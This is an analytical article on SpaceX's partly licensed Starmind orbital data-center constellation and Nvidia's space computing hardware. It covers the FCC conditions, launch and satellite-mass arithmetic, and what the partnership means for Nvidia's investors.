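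SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that its goal of adding 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year "will require thousands of launches per year." *Starmind: licensed, not proven* (Canales, 2026), a briefing for the satellite industry, compares that with the about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared across three sites. Starship had reached orbit twice. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed SpaceX's application, but the most damaging figure, the thousands of launches a year, comes from SpaceX's own prospectus.

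If all 145 flights carried 150 tonnes of Starmind satellites, at the 70 kilowatts per ton that SpaceX advertises, they would add:

145 × 150 tonnes × 70 kW per tonne = about 1.5 GW a year

Nvidia probably sells about that much hardware for ground data centers every month. The real total would be lower, because SpaceX also needs Starship for Starlink and for other customers. SpaceX has good reason to request more launches, and regulators could approve them, but it would need roughly 65 times as many to reach 100 gigawatts a year at this mass.

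### How SpaceX got its license

American satellite operators need permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to use radio frequencies. SpaceX applied on January 30 for up to a million satellites. On February 4, the FCC (2026) issued a notice inviting comments, which quoted the company's description of the project as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning a civilization that can use all the power of its star.

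SpaceX answered its critics on March 16, the day Huang presented Space-1, in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). The company said its satellites would meet the "surging demand for AI computing capacity" with abundant solar energy and radiative cooling. Nvidia used nearly the same words in December, when it introduced a product designed with SpaceX.

The FCC granted most of the application on November 25, less than ten months after SpaceX filed it. That speed favors orbit, since a developer on the ground may wait years to connect one large site to the grid. Blue Origin is still waiting for a decision on Project Sunrise, a network of up to 51,600 data-center satellites that it applied for in March. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) counts nine companies with such plans on a list kept by the Secure World Foundation,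 a group that studies the safe use of space. Of the five that are American and need the FCC's approval, only SpaceX has it.

### What the license allows

SpaceX can launch fewer satellites now than headlines about a million approved satellites implied. The license covers six altitude bands between 500 and 1,002 km, but the FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only for altitudes below 600 km. Four of the six bands are above 600 km, and Canales found that nearly all of the satellites in SpaceX's own layout would be too. SpaceX must submit a final debris plan and get the license modified before it can launch those higher satellites.

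The FCC also postponed a decision on how SpaceX may retire satellites. The company wanted permission to leave some of the higher ones in distant orbits around the Earth or the Sun instead of bringing them down within five years. According to Riley, the agency said it didn't have enough information. Disposal affects cost because a satellite needs fuel to reach either destination, which adds to its launch mass.

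The FCC allows SpaceX to use two frequency bands only for backup and emergency control of the satellites, and requires it to stop transmitting if it causes harmful interference, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. Customers' questions and answers would travel by laser to other satellites, including Starlink's, so Starmind would depend on Starlink to serve users on the ground.

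The table converts the four deadlines SpaceX has to meet into computing power and rocket flights, using the first Starmind design. At 150 kilowatts peak and 70 kilowatts per tonne, each satellite would weigh about 2.1 tonnes, and a Starship carrying 150 tonnes could launch 70 of them. The figures exclude replacement satellites.

| Deadline | Satellites required | Average computing power | Starship flights since the previous deadline |
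|---|---|---|---|
| November 2033 | 1 | 120 kW | 1 |
| November 2035 | 100,000 | 12 GW | About 1,430 |
| November 2038 | 500,000 | 60 GW | About 5,700 |
| November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 120 GW | About 7,100 |

The first deadline is easy to meet because SpaceX has seven years to get one satellite operating, and it hopes to launch that satellite next year. Meeting the last deadline would take about ten flights a day for two years. Riley reported that missing any deadline would void the license. If each satellite lasted five years, SpaceX would also have to replace 200,000 a year once the constellation was complete, which would take nearly 2,900 more flights annually.

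The FCC did not require SpaceX to post a bond that it would forfeit if it failed to build the system, so SpaceX could abandon the project at little cost. Analysts at PitchBook and Morningstar compared orbital data centers to a call option within SpaceX's value. The license is also like an option, because SpaceX can use it if Starship succeeds and let it lapse otherwise.

The FCC did not assess whether orbital data centers are commercially viable, saying that was not for it to decide. It also declined to weigh the effects on the atmosphere or astronomy. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) noted that the order does not establish that any Starmind satellite is operating.

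### Nvidia's agreements with SpaceX

Some press reports in August described a hardware agreement between Nvidia and SpaceX as exclusive. That could mean that SpaceX would buy orbital AI chips only from Nvidia, or that Nvidia would sell them only to SpaceX. The difference matters to investors because the first arrangement would protect Nvidia from competitors, while under the second Nvidia would lose all its other customers in orbit. The second also fits badly with Nvidia's later plan to let other space companies build from the same design.

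The official announcement, which Nvidia (2026) published on August 24, does not mention exclusivity and mostly concerns computing on the ground. SpaceXAI "will deploy" Nvidia's Vera processors to help run AI agents, but "plans to" extend its use of Nvidia's technology into space. The first Starmind satellite would be based on a version of the NVL72 that the two companies were still "working to adapt" to orbit. In his quotation, SpaceXAI's president, Mike Nicolls, discussed only the processors.

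The August release gives no number of satellites, price or delivery date for the space hardware. Like the March release, it ends with a statement that nothing in it is a commitment by Nvidia. A private contract may contain more detail, but investors had no order they could add to a revenue forecast.

On December 1, the companies named the adapted system Kyber Galaxy and said they were designing it together. It links 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, as many as the ground rack. SpaceX plans to launch the first one in the second half of 2027, and Riley reported that Musk thought the satellite could reach orbit as early as the third quarter. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy*, also reported a planned 2027 launch.

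Even the ground version of this hardware is new. Nvidia planned to begin production shipments of Vera Rubin in the fall of 2026, so by December customers had at most a few months of experience with it. That leaves about a year to learn which parts fail before SpaceX launches a system into orbit, where nobody can repair it.

### Whether Kyber Galaxy fits on the satellite

Nvidia wants to make Kyber Galaxy a third of the ground rack's size and weight. GeekRadar correctly described this as an aim, while TechSpot and others reported it as already achieved. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit*, put the weight at roughly half a metric ton and described how the system was adapted for space: it has no internal cables, recovers from radiation errors, and uses materials that release little gas in a vacuum, where the gas can settle on lenses and radiators.

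Half a tonne is light for 72 GPUs, but the satellite also needs solar panels and radiators. The table adds up the masses of the main parts for a satellite with 150 kilowatts of computing, assuming it carries one Kyber Galaxy. It uses Forethought's figures for Starlink-type solar panels and for a stripped-down design, and Turyshev's range for radiators.

| Part | Light estimate | Heavy estimate |
|---|---|---|
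| Kyber Galaxy | 0.50 tonnes | 0.50 tonnes |
| Solar panels | 0.79 tonnes | 1.65 tonnes |
| Radiators | 0.75 tonnes | 3.75 tonnes |
| Total | 2.04 tonnes | 5.90 tonnes |

SpaceX's advertised ratio implies a whole satellite of about 2.14 tonnes. With the lightest parts, that leaves only 100 kg for the frame, engines, fuel, shielding and laser links. With heavier parts, the satellite would weigh almost three times the implied mass. The design could still work, because SpaceX builds more satellites than anyone else and may have better radiators than Turyshev assumed. But its target leaves hardly any room for the weight that spacecraft usually gain between design and completion.

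Nvidia's part of the work is therefore essential. If the computer weighed 1.5 tonnes, three times Kyber Galaxy's reported weight, it and the lightest solar panels would together exceed the satellite's planned total mass. If SpaceX still misses its mass target, the added cost depends on Starship's launch price. Each extra tonne would add $1.5 million at $1,500 per kilogram, or $100,000 at $100 per kilogram.

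The power supply could also limit performance. SpaceX lists the satellite's computing payload at 120 kilowatts on average. If a ground rack draws 200 kilowatts, the orbital version would have to run on 60% of that. Cutting a chip's power usually slows it by a smaller percentage, so the orbital rack would probably deliver more than 60% of the ground rack's performance, but its 72 GPUs may not match 72 on the ground.

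### What happened to Space-1

Nvidia has not said that Kyber Galaxy replaces Space-1, but the evidence suggests it does. Nvidia's space computing page listed Space-1 in August, and a version for another region still did on November 1. The version online on December 2 no longer includes Space-1 or the claim of 25 times the performance of an H100.

The new page offers Kyber Galaxy at two levels of performance, comparable to Nvidia's NVL72 and NVL4. The number in each name is the number of linked GPUs, so the smaller version should have about four. Space-1 would also have had four if the picture behind Huang in March showed two Vera Rubin chips, with two GPUs each, as SiliconANGLE thought. The simplest explanation is that Nvidia kept a small module in its plans and gave it the new family's name.

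Nvidia could also have canceled Space-1 and designed something different, or left it off the page by mistake. It has no obligation to explain, because it never sold the module or promised a date. The uncertainty matters most to Cowboy Space, formerly Aetherflux, the only March partner that named Space-1 as the product it planned to use. The smaller Kyber Galaxy might suit Cowboy Space, but Nvidia has published even less about it than about the larger version.

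The result is awkward for investors who bought Nvidia shares in March because of Space-1. The company's ambitions in orbit have grown, but Space-1 apparently disappeared from its catalog within nine months without reaching a customer.

### Designs, orders and working hardware

By early December, most of the larger projects had not moved beyond the permission or design stage. News coverage often grouped flights, licenses and product announcements together as signs of momentum, although they are very different kinds of evidence.

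| Item | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Jetson Orin on Planet and Kepler satellites | Flown |
| Starcloud-1, with one H100 | Flown; ran small tests |
| IGX Thor for Planet | Tested; flight planned |
| Starmind | Licensed in part; first satellite planned for 2027 |
| Blue Origin's Project Sunrise | Application under review |
| Kyber Galaxy | Design announced; no order size or price published |
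| Space-1 | Announced in March; no longer on Nvidia's product page |

There is no published binding order for orbital data-center hardware that states a quantity and a price. SpaceX will presumably need to obtain at least one Kyber Galaxy for the 2027 launch. At an assumed price of $5 million, one system would bring Nvidia about what it earns in six minutes. A published order for hundreds would be the first real evidence of demand large enough that investors might notice.

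### The pick-and-shovel argument after nine months

The pick-and-shovel argument assumed that Nvidia would have many customers in space. That has happened for its small Jetson computers, which Planet, Kepler and makers of satellite electronics all use. The list of partners has also grown, but the sums are small. If a Jetson Orin costs $2,000 and an H100 costs $30,000 (illustrative prices), Kepler's 40 modules and Starcloud's GPU were worth $110,000 together. One Kyber Galaxy at $5 million would bring in about 45 times as much.

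Nvidia has one large prospective customer for orbital data centers, SpaceX, whose satellites depend on its unfinished Starship rocket. If Starship is three years late, Nvidia's largest orbital project probably will be too. Nvidia can limit the damage by reusing the chips and software it makes for data centers on the ground.

Nvidia could also sell the design to others, but those customers may depend on SpaceX too. A startup such as Starcloud needs a company to launch its satellites, and SpaceX, the cheapest, plans to compete with it. The alternatives are currently weak. Canales has reported that the Vulcan rocket is out of service after a failure in November and that the next flight of Blue Origin's New Glenn has slipped to January. Even Amazon, which opposed SpaceX's data-center application, has booked launches on SpaceX's Falcon 9. SpaceX's prices and launch scheduling could therefore affect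 how many other companies can put Nvidia's chips into orbit.

Nvidia has a good reason to accept this dependence. EconoTimes reported in November that Musk said SpaceX could add about 10 gigawatts of AI computing capacity on the ground in 2027, about the capacity of 83,000 of the first Starmind satellites. If helping with one satellite makes SpaceX more likely to fill its ground data centers with Nvidia's chips, the work could pay for itself even if Starmind never grows beyond a demonstration. Neither company has described the deal that way, but that motive would explain why their August announcement dealt mainly with computers on Earth.

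If SpaceX ran short of cash, it would probably cut its purchases for use on the ground as well as in orbit, and Nvidia has far more to lose on the ground. Shareholders who wanted a broad bet on the space industry have so far got a few small customers and a closer tie to a very large one, SpaceX. An order for Kyber Galaxy from a second operator, especially one with its own rockets such as Blue Origin, would do more to restore the original case for that bet than another announcement with SpaceX.
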